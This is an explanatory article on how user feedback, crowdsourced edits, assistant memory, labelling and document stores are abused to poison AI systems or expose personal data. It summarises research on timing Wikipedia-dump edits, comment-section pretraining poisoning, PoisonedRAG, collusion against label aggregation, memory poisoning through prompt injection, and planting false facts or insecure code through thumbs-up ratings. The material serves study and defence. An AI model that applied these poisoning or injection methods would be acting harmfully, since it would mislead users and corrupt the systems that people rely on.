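# How user feedback, corrections and memory features are abused to plant falsehoods and expose personal data

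## What correction channels are and how they can be abused

Many AI systems have correction channels, which are features that let users change what the system later says or does. For example, a user can rate an answer, edit an entry in a public database, ask an assistant to remember something, or ask a support desk to fix account details. Companies build these channels because their systems make mistakes and users are often the first to notice. Some people abuse the channels to plant falsehoods or get access to someone else's personal data.

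A customer asks an AI assistant when a bakery closes on Saturdays, and the assistant says six o'clock. She arrives at half past five, finds the door locked, and reports the mistake. Her correction may disappear when the conversation ends, or it may be kept as persistent state in any of four places: the model's weights, a record shared by many people, the assistant's memory of this one customer, or an account record at a company. The harm a false report could do depends mostly on which of these it reaches.

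### Where a correction ends up

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The customer's complaint can affect them if she presses the thumbs-down button. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating in either direction allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Developers can use such ratings for preference tuning, which trains a model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. One complaint about a bakery will probably change nothing, but a falsehood that the model did learn would reach everyone who uses the model, with nothing on the screen to show its source.

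Whatever a model learned from a chat would also stay in the model after the user deleted the chat. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted Claude chats from its storage within 30 days. If users withdraw permission to train on their chats, Anthropic says it will leave the chats out of future training runs, but the data remains in finished models and in runs already under way.

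Nobody can simply delete a falsehood from a model, because models do not store text like a database. Anthropic warns people who want their personal data corrected or erased that this limits what it can do for them. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him. OpenAI said it could neither prevent such errors nor correct them, according to a complaint that his organisation, noyb, filed in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the case was still pending in late 2025. Nobody had planted the wrong birth date, but a planted error would be just as hard to correct.

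Researchers use "machine unlearning" for attempts to remove the influence of particular training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term for methods that produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They consider an exact match rarely attainable for large models. They argue that much of what is called unlearning only stops a model from producing the material in response to the expected questions, and that a paraphrase or translation often brings it back. Experiments in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) suggest that developers can find and repair corrupted text-summarisation models after training. However, those were open-source models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves for a single task, so they were much narrower than a general assistant.

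Suppose instead that the customer suggests new hours on Google Maps. In countries that have the feature, Google lets anyone who signs in suggest such edits, and it reviews every suggestion. If hers is approved, the new hours reach everyone who looks up the bakery or whose assistant consults the map. A false entry lasts until somebody notices it and a fix passes review, or until another of Google's sources overwrites it. Even approved edits can be overwritten, according to Google's *Maps user-generated content policy*. Fixing an entry takes less work than retraining a model. Google typically reviews an owner's own edits within ten minutes, though some reviews take as long as 30 days, according to its *Understand what happens to your Business Profile edits*.

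False edits to a business listing can be hard to notice. The Serbian Crown, a restaurant in northern Virginia, lost much of its business in early 2012 and later closed. According to BGR, its owner later discovered that Google had been listing it as closed on Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays, and he suspected a rival. He sued, arguing that Google should check changes with owners. Google's lawyers called the claims "meritless", according to IT Pro's *Restaurant owner sues Google for Maps hack*. The rival's involvement is an allegation, but if the owner's account is right, the wrong listing helped put the restaurant out of business before anyone there checked it.

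The customer might also have corrected the assistant in conversation, and the hours may then end up in its long-term memory, the notes that an assistant or agent stores in one session and consults in later ones. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser.) According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can type a correction into the summary of what ChatGPT has stored about them. A false note normally misleads one person, but it can do so repeatedly, since ChatGPT may use memory even when it words a web search. OpenAI says that saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change over time.

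To remove such a note, the user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where the information first came up, and then clear it from any files or connected apps that also contain it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The summary can leave things out, so a user who sees no errors in it can't be certain that the memory has none. OpenAI may also train its models on remembered information from personal accounts that have the training setting switched on.

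A company keeps a customer's identity and contact details in an account record. Suppose the person complaining about the bakery's hours claims to be the baker, and asks a support desk to change the email address on the bakery's account so that she can log in and fix them. The new address would determine who can speak for the bakery. If the claim is false and the desk makes the change, the real baker loses her account, and the impostor gains her private messages and control of what the public reads about the bakery. The damage lasts until the company accepts that it made a mistake. To regain access, the baker has to go through account recovery, the procedure for people who can no longer log in, which may be the same procedure the impostor used. The Instagram takeovers of 2026 involved this procedure.

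Other defences also depend on account records. In April 2026 Google began emailing verified owners about important edits to their listings before the edits go live (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*). Such a warning would have been useful to the Serbian Crown's owner, but it only works while the email address on file belongs to the owner.

### Poisoning and prompt injection

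Poisoning means placing false or harmful material in data that a system will later learn from or consult. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a narrower definition in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, where a poisoning attack is interference with a model during training. But it also writes of poisoning the knowledge base that a finished model consults. The wider sense suits correction channels better because only one of the four places involves training. NIST points out that training on human feedback is exposed to poisoning by design because developers may deliberately gather that feedback from many people.

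Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that a model treats as an instruction even though its user did not write it. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel. NIST compares it to SQL injection, in which a database runs a command that someone has typed into a field meant for data.

Prompt injection by itself tends to end with the conversation, but a planted memory may come back weeks later in a conversation "the attacker has nothing to do with", as David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026) in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. Prompt injection can plant such a memory when the injected text leads an assistant to write itself a note. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the attacker then needs to succeed only once,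 because the agent will later retrieve the note as part of its own trusted knowledge.

Provenance, a record of where a piece of stored information came from and who had authority to supply it, would help at that moment. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism for tracking it in current agent systems. Without one, an agent cannot reliably tell a note its user dictated from one it took from a stranger's web page.

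### Three positions for an attacker

The simplest attacker is an ordinary user who submits false reports from a genuine account. A single false report about a bakery looks exactly like an honest mistake, so the system's main protection is that other users will contradict it. A Sybil attack removes that protection by letting one person use many accounts to gain the influence of many people. According to Samantaray, Google restricted posting from more than 782,000 accounts in 2025 and removed over 13 million fake business profiles. Neither figure counts Sybil attacks, but they suggest that false identities are not scarce.

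An outsider can abuse the channel without touching it directly, by putting text in a web page, email or document that an assistant later reads for someone else. NIST notes that the victim is often the assistant's own user, who may only have asked for a summary. Researchers have planted false memories in ChatGPT and other assistants this way.

An impostor persuades the system that he is the user. Because the system is supposed to do what the account holder asks, he can give it orders openly instead of disguising them as data. A filter that scans web pages for hidden instructions won't stop him, or an ordinary user who lies.

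Research on attacks against AI covers the three unevenly. Dash and colleagues study only outsiders. They assume the attacker cannot impersonate the user, and they leave out cases where several users share one memory. NIST covers both the system's own user and the third party, but leaves attacks that look more like traditional cybersecurity to other taxonomies. Lying to a support desk about who you are is a traditional attack, even when the support desk is a language model, so AI security and traditional cybersecurity research can both easily overlook it.

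### False content in, personal data out

An attacker may try to use a correction channel to insert false content so that the system misinforms people. NIST would class this as an integrity violation, meaning that the system performs against its intended purpose and produces what the attacker wants. An attacker may also try to extract personal data through the channel, which NIST calls a privacy compromise.

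The same channel can be used to plant falsehoods and expose personal data because a stored entry can affect what the system does next, including what it does with the data it holds. A false note about closing times makes a customer arrive too late, while one about how to handle her messages could send them to a stranger. In an account record, a false email address can also give an impostor access to the customer's data. NIST describes attacks on assistants that combine the two harms. In one proof of concept, text planted by researchers led a model to coax a user into giving her name and then pass it on.

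A thumbs-down rating can help push a falsehood into a model, but it doesn't reveal anyone else's data to the person who gives it. The privacy risk is to honest raters. Someone who marks down a poor answer about her medication may be releasing the whole conversation for training, including anything else she mentioned in it. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data.

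### Why companies don't just close the channel

A correction channel that refuses strangers also refuses honest corrections, and most strangers are honest. Russell (2011), in *Combatting Spammy Closed Listing Labels on Google Maps*, made this case for Google after pranksters and spammers had been marking open businesses as closed. He wrote that the company could not have staff in every town and that the vast majority of users' edits had made the map better. At the time, a report put a label on the listing saying that the place was reportedly closed, before anyone had reviewed it. Within days, Google dropped that label and began to wait for its own review before changing anything. True and false reports of closure now both had to get past a reviewer, so some customers would travel to shops that neighbours had already reported shut.

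The scale has grown considerably since then. Samantaray reports that users suggested 80 million updates to business details in 2025, and that Google blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits. Google does not say whether the two counts overlap, so they can't be used to calculate a rejection rate. Some of the blocked edits may well have been right, since an unverified edit isn't necessarily false.

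Wikis, websites that their readers can edit, provide a better measure of how much useful input caution keeps out. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis hosted by the company Wikia that had started requiring people to log in before editing. They compared each wiki just before and just after the change. In a typical wiki, edits that other contributors later reversed fell by 77%, from 44 a week to 10. Edits that survived also fell, by 34%, from 617 a week to 409, so the rule kept out about six good edits for every bad one. Even people who already had accounts contributed less afterwards, perhaps because they had fewer newcomers' edits to respond to.

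The effect varied, with surviving edits increasing in 50 of the wikis, and Hill and Shaw do not claim that the result extends to wikis that never made the change. Counting edits also gives a restored comma the same weight as a false report that a restaurant has closed, though one such report could matter more to the restaurant than many restored commas. Still, requiring a login is about the mildest barrier possible, and it would barely slow down someone prepared to open a hundred accounts.

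Memory involves the same trade-off. Dash and colleagues found that agents which write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, but this readiness also lets an agent improve with use. Account recovery leaves the least room for caution, because it exists for people who have lost the password or phone that would normally prove who they are. A support desk that insisted on the normal proof would turn away the people it was set up to help.

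## Crowdsourced edits and labels that AI systems learn from

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, but other editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so most readers never see it. Wikipedia forbids AI developers to crawl the live site, so they normally take their text from the dumps it offers instead, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia made at regular intervals. If an article contains a false sentence when it is copied, the sentence stays in that dump however quickly an editor removes it from the article. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could make this happen without relying on luck.

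### How much of Wikipedia was exposed

At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied its English edition twice a month. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day. The order and pace changed little from one copy to the next, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when an article would be copied. A false edit made shortly before then would only have to stay up until the article was copied.

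The researchers thought it would be unethical to test this with real edits, so they measured how long reverted edits had lasted over the 18 months to June 2022. They identified reversions by phrases that editors often put in their comments, and assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which makes some bad edits look shorter-lived than they were. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

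An attacker has to edit an article before it is copied into the dump, but editing too early gives editors more time to notice. For each article, Carlini and colleagues used the probability that an edit would survive until the article was copied, or zero if the edit might have come too late. They chose the timing with the highest average across all articles, which was 6.5%. Someone who made one edit to every article with that timing could have expected at least 6.5% of those edits to end up in the dump.

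Nobody could really have done that, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses, which the estimate ignores. But the estimate also assumes only one attempt per article, and someone targeting a handful of articles could have tried again. Carlini and colleagues knew of no case of anyone poisoning a dataset of this size.

Repeating the analysis for 35 other languages showed that 22 were more exposed than English. The estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia for languages other than English. The multilingual version of BERT, an early Google language model, was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

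Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect nearly 90% of the articles (1 − 2.5/24), unless someone used more accounts to restore the false text. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each dump before release and apply any reversions that trusted editors made in the meantime. Half of all reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would cut the vandalism in a dump to about a fifth. Those percentages only count edits that somebody eventually reverted, and waiting does not remove vandalism that nobody notices.

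### What has changed since 2023

Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness to researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the researchers acknowledged it. The foundation has since started to replace the system that produced the dumps. The foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* now labels the old dumps as deprecated and sends users to new exports. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, an engineering record from 2025, says these exports come from a stored table of wiki content and gives reliable service as the reason for the change. The change may also be removing the predictable timetable that the 2023 study exploited. But neither document mentions a random order or a waiting period, and without a wait an export can still contain a false edit that editors remove an hour later.

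Developers can take their own precautions. In April 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, added a revert-risk score, which estimates how likely editors are to undo a change, to the data it supplies from Wikidata, the foundation's database of facts. It also sells a live feed of every change, including reversions, that developers can use to keep an existing copy up to date. Neither helps a developer who only downloads a dump. NVIDIA's *Wikipedia*, a guide to the company's toolkit for preparing training data, describes a pipeline that downloads dumps automatically.

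Wikipedia also makes up a smaller share of training data than it once did. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. The first figure is a share of words and the second a share of documents, so they aren't directly comparable. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) also point out in *Small edits, large models* that many developers give Wikipedia extra weight. Still, most of the text now comes from elsewhere on the web.

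Graf and colleagues therefore studied comment sections, where strangers can add text to a much wider range of pages. They used saved pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use, and replaced existing comments with their own so that nothing went onto the live web. About 3.4% of pages had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to discard foreign-language or low-quality pages. This gave a planted comment about a 4% chance of reaching the training set. Since most pages have no comments, an attacker who tried pages at random would succeed on only about 0.13% of them. The estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, so moderation would lower it.

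A 0.13% chance, applied to the whole archive, covers more documents than all of Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 250 documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. They estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many through. Planting a false fact could require a quite different number, because it has to compete with true statements about the same subject.

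To see whether such text changes a model, they trained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.001% to 0.1%. The models came to favour the same company, but later training on clean chat examples removed much of this bias. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. If that trend continued, a large commercial model would retain little of a bias planted this way, though it isn't safe to extrapolate that far from models this small.

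### False facts in a document store

A false edit can also mislead an AI system that never trains on it. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program looks through a store of documents for the passages most similar to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. If the store includes a false passage, the model may repeat it straight away.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured how few passages this takes. The researchers picked 100 factual questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five passages per question supporting that answer. The store already held 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia, and the search program retrieved five at a time. The imagined attacker could add passages but could neither read the store nor query the model. Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions, and each of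 seven other models did so for at least 88%. On two other stores, PaLM 2 gave the wrong answer 99% and 91% of the time.

The size of the store offered almost no protection because the model read only five passages from it. On average, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so genuine ones rarely reached the model. When Zou and colleagues let more genuine passages through, the attack worked less often. An operator would have had trouble noticing the attack in routine tests because the planted passages changed none of the answers to 1,000 unrelated questions.

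The attack also succeeded 94% to 100% of the time against a chatbot that drew on 21 million passages from a 2018 Wikipedia dump. It was less successful against an agent that searched in several steps, working 52% to 72% of the time. All of these models are now several generations old. Zou and colleagues put the attack passages directly into their own stores. They cite Carlini and colleagues' 6.5% as evidence that someone could do the same through Wikipedia, but they did not test whether its editors would have removed the passages.

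They tried four defences:

- **Rewording the question before the search**, so that it would match the planted passages less closely. Success fell from 97% to 87% on the main store, and from 91% to 79% on the store where the defence helped most.
- **Filtering out unnatural text.** The planted passages read like ordinary prose, so any filter strict enough to catch them also threw out a large part of the genuine store.
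- **Removing exact duplicates.** This made no difference, since the planted passages all had different wording.
- **Retrieving 50 passages instead of five.** This helped most. On one store, success dropped from 99% to 41%.

Even the last result is not reassuring, because the planted passages then made up only about a tenth of what the model read. They presumably worked so well because they answered the question directly, while many of the genuine passages only touched on the subject. Reading 50 passages for every question also takes a lot of computation, and an attacker can respond by planting more.

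### Counting workers' votes

Developers also train models on labels that people supply, such as whether a review is positive or a photograph shows a dog. Because paid workers and volunteers make mistakes, companies often give each item to several people and combine their answers. The simplest method is majority voting, which counts every vote equally and picks the most common answer.

The Dawid-Skene model gives more weight to reliable workers without knowing the right answers in advance. It assigns each worker a set of error rates, such as how often she marks an open shop as closed. A program can start from the majority's answers, use them to estimate every worker's error rates, use those rates to work out the labels again, and repeat until the results stop changing. The model assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which isn't true when they collude.

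Suppose five workers label the same ten shops as open or closed. A, B and C are honest, while D and E collude to mislabel shops 1 to 6. A makes an honest mistake about shop 1, and all the other labels are correct. Majority voting gets shops 2 to 6 right by three votes to two, but it gets shop 1 wrong because A's mistake gives the colluders a majority.

A simplified version of Dawid-Skene corrects this. It gives each worker a single weight, ln((agreements + 1) / (disagreements + 1)), where an agreement is an answer that matches the current label. Adding 1 to each count keeps the weight finite for a worker with no disagreements. A has matched the majority every time and gets 2.40. B and C have each differed once, on shop 1, and get 1.61. D and E have matched it half the time and get zero. On shop 1, B and C's combined weight of 3.22 now exceeds A's 2.40, so the label changes to the correct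 one.

Now let two more colluders, F and G, give the same answers as D and E. The four of them outnumber the honest workers on all six shops, and the weights turn around:

| Worker | Agreements with two colluders | Weight | Agreements with four colluders | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest, one mistake) | 10 of 10 | 2.40 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| B and C (honest) | 9 of 10 | 1.61 | 4 of 10 | −0.34 |
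| Colluders | 5 of 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 2.40 |

All six false labels stand, and further rounds won't change them. B and C, who made no mistakes, have negative weights, so the program treats their answers as slight evidence for the opposite. The weighted method therefore reports the false labels with confidence. Majority voting would have got the same six shops wrong, but by only one vote on most of them, which might have prompted somebody to check.

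Colluders can decide an item's label if they are a majority of the people who label it, even if they are a minority of the whole workforce. If each item goes to three people drawn at random from a large pool, and 10% of the pool is colluding, the colluders will have at least two of the three votes on about 2.8% of items. If 30% of the pool is colluding, that rises to about 22%.

Neither majority voting nor Dawid-Skene is better in every case. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a crowd of careless workers with a few experts among them, where the experts are outvoted under majority voting but Dawid-Skene identifies them. But when workers are experts on only one type of item, Dawid-Skene can give their labels too much weight on the other type and do worse than majority voting.

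*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) tested several methods in a simulation with 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two methods that estimate reliability statistically stayed accurate until saboteurs made up around 35% of the workers, though their results became less consistent between runs. A simpler weighted vote did worst, and became less accurate than plain majority voting at around 30% saboteurs.

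### An attack on numerical labels

Far fewer attackers can do damage if they build up a good record first. In the example above, if D and E had lied only about shop 1, they would have matched the majority every time and earned the top weight of 2.40, and the system would have kept their false label. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who exploit this in systems where the labels are numbers. Such systems typically take a weighted average of workers' answers and give more weight to workers whose answers are closer to it.

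In one dataset used by Fang and colleagues, 38 workers had rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The researchers added malicious workers until these made up 10% of all workers. By their formula, that means four extra workers and one malicious rating beside the ten honest ones on each targeted text. The average squared change in the targeted texts' final scores was 93.69, which corresponds to almost ten points on the original scale. Malicious workers who rated at random barely moved the scores.

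The attack worked because the malicious workers rated texts much as everyone else did when they had little chance of changing the score, and the system gave their ratings more weight as a result. In a test where 20% of workers were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the honest ones, so a company that looked for attackers among its least trusted workers would have missed them. Fang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see all the honest ratings. The attack was weaker when the attacker could see only some of them.

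They also tested two defences. One sorts an item's ratings by size, divides them into groups, takes the weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages, so that a few extreme ratings cannot shift the result much. The other removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. The second worked better, but the company must know that it is under attack and how many of its workers are malicious, which would rarely be the case in practice. Both become less effective as the number of attackers grows. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious sources, the median method still left an average squared error of 14.57, equivalent to a typical error of nearly four degrees.

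### What reversion can and cannot repair

When an editor reverts a false edit, the live article is correct again, and any system that consults it afterwards gets the correct text. The reversion does not change dumps that people have already downloaded, or models already trained on them. A document store is corrected as soon as its operator refreshes it, which is an advantage over a trained model, but some operators rarely do so. A chatbot like the one Zou and colleagues built from a 2018 dump would keep repeating a falsehood from that dump years after editors had removed it from the live article.

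There is usually nobody to revert a false label. Workers don't normally see one another's answers, and the public sees none, so the company has to use statistics to find the false ones. If it has recorded who gave which answer, it can drop a dishonest worker's labels and recalculate the rest, but it must then retrain any model that learned from the old ones. The same is true of users' ratings of chatbot answers, which are also labels, and often only one person has rated each answer.

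Editors also have no reason to revert an accurate edit. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced facts about animal welfare to articles on companies and politicians. Brazilek and colleagues trained a small model on text from 125 edits by the group, mixed with an equal amount of unrelated Wikipedia text, and estimated which passages most influenced its predictions on questions about animal welfare. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages all came from the group's edits. On other questions about the same companies, the group's passages ranked no higher than expected by chance.

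This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The group's text made up half of that training data, but it would be a tiny fraction of a real training set. Since the other half was about unrelated subjects, any text on animal welfare might have had the same effect. Brazilek and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot would tell users. They are advocates who recommend such editing as a cheap way to influence AI. But the edits broke no rules, so if they do change what models say, reverting rule-breaking edits will not undo the change.

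Dishonest editors can also revert accurate edits. Carlini and colleagues therefore wanted Wikipedia to accept only trusted editors' changes while it held back a dump, because attackers could otherwise use the waiting period to delete true statements. Even trusted editors are not always a safeguard. Brazilek and colleagues cite research on the Serbo-Croatian editions of Wikipedia, where a small group took over the governance. When people who can revert edits plant falsehoods, they can also remove the corrections.

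## Thumbs up and thumbs down: the MIT experiment on planting facts

*LLM Hypnosis*, by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues, tested whether users can plant falsehoods in a language model by rating its answers. Rating gives a user less control than editing a Wikipedia article that a model may later learn from, because the user can only approve or disapprove of text the model wrote. After training on nothing but ratings, small models picked invented facts over ordinary answers, though they repeated those facts much less often when the facts weren't offered as a choice. The MIT group first posted the paper in July 2025 and has since revised and retitled it.

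### How a rating reaches other people

The attacker in the experiment has an ordinary account. He can write prompts and press thumbs up or thumbs down, but he can't write the model's answers or change the training data in any other way. He gets the model to produce a mixture of false and harmless answers, and uses his ratings to favour the false ones. If the company uses those ratings for preference tuning, the model becomes more likely to give the false answers.

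This affects other people because everyone who uses the model shares the same weights. The same weights produce answers to related questions, so an adjustment made for one wording carries over, to some extent, to others. Hilel and colleagues found that part of the change spread from the attacker's own unusual prompts to plain questions about the same subject.

The attacker can only reward a falsehood that the model has produced, but models often produce one when asked. In the researchers' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the requested false answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5 about 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. The models were following the user's instructions rather than getting the facts wrong, and a model that never wrote a false sentence on request would be useless for fiction. The researchers did not go on to train GPT-5 on the ratings, so its figure covers only this first step.

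### The KTO and DPO objectives

For most of their runs, Hilel and colleagues used a training method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (*KTO*, 2024) designed it to learn from individual answers that someone has marked as good or bad, which is what a thumbs button supplies. They named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

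Training works by reducing a number called the loss. The KTO loss is:

```
loss = average of [ λ − v(x, y) ] over all rated answers

v(x, y) = λ × σ( β × (r − z₀) )   if the answer got a thumbs up
v(x, y) = λ × σ( β × (z₀ − r) )   if the answer got a thumbs down

r = ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )
```

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the prompt and y is the answer.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x. π₀(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before the training.
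- r shows how far training has changed the probability of the answer. It is zero if nothing has changed, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.
- z₀ is the reference point. It measures how far the model has moved away from the frozen copy in general, across all the answers it might give to the prompt. Calculating it exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it by matching prompts with answers that belong to other prompts.
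- σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β controls how quickly the benefit of a further change levels off. Hilel and colleagues used 0.1, a common default.
- λ is the weight of a rating. It can differ between thumbs up and thumbs down, but both are normally 1.

For an answer with a thumbs up, with λ at 1, β at 0.1 and z₀ at 0, the loss before training is 0.5, because r is 0 and σ(0) is 0.5. If training makes the answer 20 times as likely, r rises to about 3 and the loss falls to 0.43. Making every answer more likely doesn't reduce the loss, because z₀ then rises along with r. The model has to learn what distinguishes the well-rated answers from the others.

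Nothing in the formula measures whether an answer is true. At the start of training, r is zero for every answer, so a thumbs up for a falsehood counts the same as a thumbs up for a fact.

The formula could limit the damage, because a rating loses influence as r moves far from z₀ in either direction. With β at 0.1, an answer with a thumbs up whose r has fallen 50 below z₀ has less than 3% of its original influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps the model ignore mislabelled examples, since a well-rated answer that keeps becoming less likely during training may have got its thumbs up by mistake. But the answer only becomes less likely if other ratings push against it, and nobody else has rated answers about an animal that the attacker invented.

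The main alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where somebody has said which is better:

```
loss = average of [ −ln σ( β × (r₁ − r₂) ) ] over all pairs
```

Here r₁ belongs to the preferred answer and r₂ to the rejected one. DPO compares the preferred answer with the rejected one instead of with KTO's general reference point, so training only has to increase the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order, while KTO gradually reduces the weight of answers that remain hard for the model to learn.

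The two methods also differ when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of the people comparing two answers prefer a false one and 40% prefer a true one, with β at 0.1. If DPO training ran to its ideal end point, it would multiply the odds of the false answer against the true one by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. A model that began 100 times more likely to give the true answer would still favour the true answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this a fault in DPO because the minority's choice can win, whereas a KTO update moves the model towards the majority's choice. But if the majority consisted of one person's fake accounts, this fault would help keep the model from adopting the false answer.

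Hilel and colleagues repeated their basic experiments with DPO, keeping the same starting model, data and poisoned shares. The abstract of the revised *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effects persisted under both KTO and DPO, so the weakness is unlikely to come from a quirk of the KTO formula. The experiments did not test how either method handles a dispute, because nobody contradicted the attacker about the planted facts.

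### What the models learned

The researchers trained open models with 7 billion weights, such as Zephyr-7B. In a typical run, 200 of the 2,000 rated answers (10%) came from the attacker, and the rest simulated ordinary users' ratings. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and a run took less than an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip.

Some of the planted facts described things that do not exist, including an African jungle animal called a "Wag", so the model could not have learned them anywhere else. The researchers tested the model with multiple-choice questions that offered the false statement alongside an ordinary answer. A model without poisoned ratings chose the false statement 5% of the time. The rate rose to 51% after one version of the attack and 65% after another. When the researchers let the attacker write the training data directly,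 it reached 97%. An attacker limited to ratings therefore achieved between half and about two-thirds of the possible increase.

A model guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the increase from 5% to 51%, though large, could mean that the model had become unsure, not that it had firmly learned the falsehood. Multiple-choice questions also help the attacker by showing the model the false statement, which ordinary users wouldn't do.

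The group therefore also asked open questions, such as what a Wag is, and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 1, with 70% of the score for stating the planted claim and 30% for subtler signs of its influence. Answers counted as poisoned if they scored 0.4 or higher, so they had to contain at least part of the claim. Hilel and colleagues report a rate of 11% for invented subjects on their ICLR workshop poster, in runs with a large volume of training data. For these tests they also lowered the learning rate and went through the ratings three times instead of once, because the model's output could otherwise break down.

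The 11% figure is a better guide than the 65% figure to what a user would see. That rate would still be serious in a commercial product, since one in nine answers about the subject would be false. But a company's testers could easily miss the problem if they asked about the subject only once or twice.

A company comparing its new model with the old one would be even less likely to notice the problem on a general test. Scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened exam covering many school and university subjects, barely changed after the attack.

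Other runs planted false financial news: Apple had cancelled production of the iPhone 17, the S&P 500 had fallen 9% in a day, the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by 1.5 percentage points at an emergency meeting, and US unemployment had jumped to 10.4%. According to the poster, models chose the false story in 86.7% of multiple-choice questions but gave it in only 8% of open answers.

The stories may have been easier to plant than the animals because they concern real institutions and resemble events that do happen. A model's weights also contain no information about what happened after its training data ended. Ratings would be a slow way to manipulate markets, though, because an AI company has to collect them, train a new model and release it. By then, traders would have known for weeks that the index had not crashed. A false claim about a company's past would stay believable for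 longer.

In the third kind of run, the researchers tried to make a model write insecure code. They rewarded code that contacts a website without checking that the site is genuine, which lets someone in between read or change what the program sends. Such code runs normally, so a programmer who didn't look for the fault might never notice it. The model came to favour the insecure version 53% of the time, but 40% of the ratings in that run were poisoned.

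The set of tests was small. The first version of the paper covered two factual prompts, four news stories and one coding fault, all on a single model, and warned that the results might depend on the particular content. The revised version added another invented animal, the DPO comparison and the open questions.

### Earlier experiments gave the attacker more control

Researchers already knew that false preference data could change a model, but they had assumed an attacker with better access. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *RLHFPoison* (2023), the attacker reverses choices made by the people who compare answers for a developer. The method, RankPoison, searches the whole dataset for the comparisons most useful to reverse. Wang and colleagues aimed to make a model's answers longer, which would cost customers more where companies charge by length. After they reversed 5% of the choices, the model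 gave longer answers than a clean model to 73% of test prompts. When they instead reversed a random 5% of the suitable comparisons, the figure was 57%.

A single dishonest worker would see only the comparisons assigned to her, so she could not make that selection. She could still reverse a choice between two answers that someone else supplied, whereas a chatbot user must first get the model to produce the answers.

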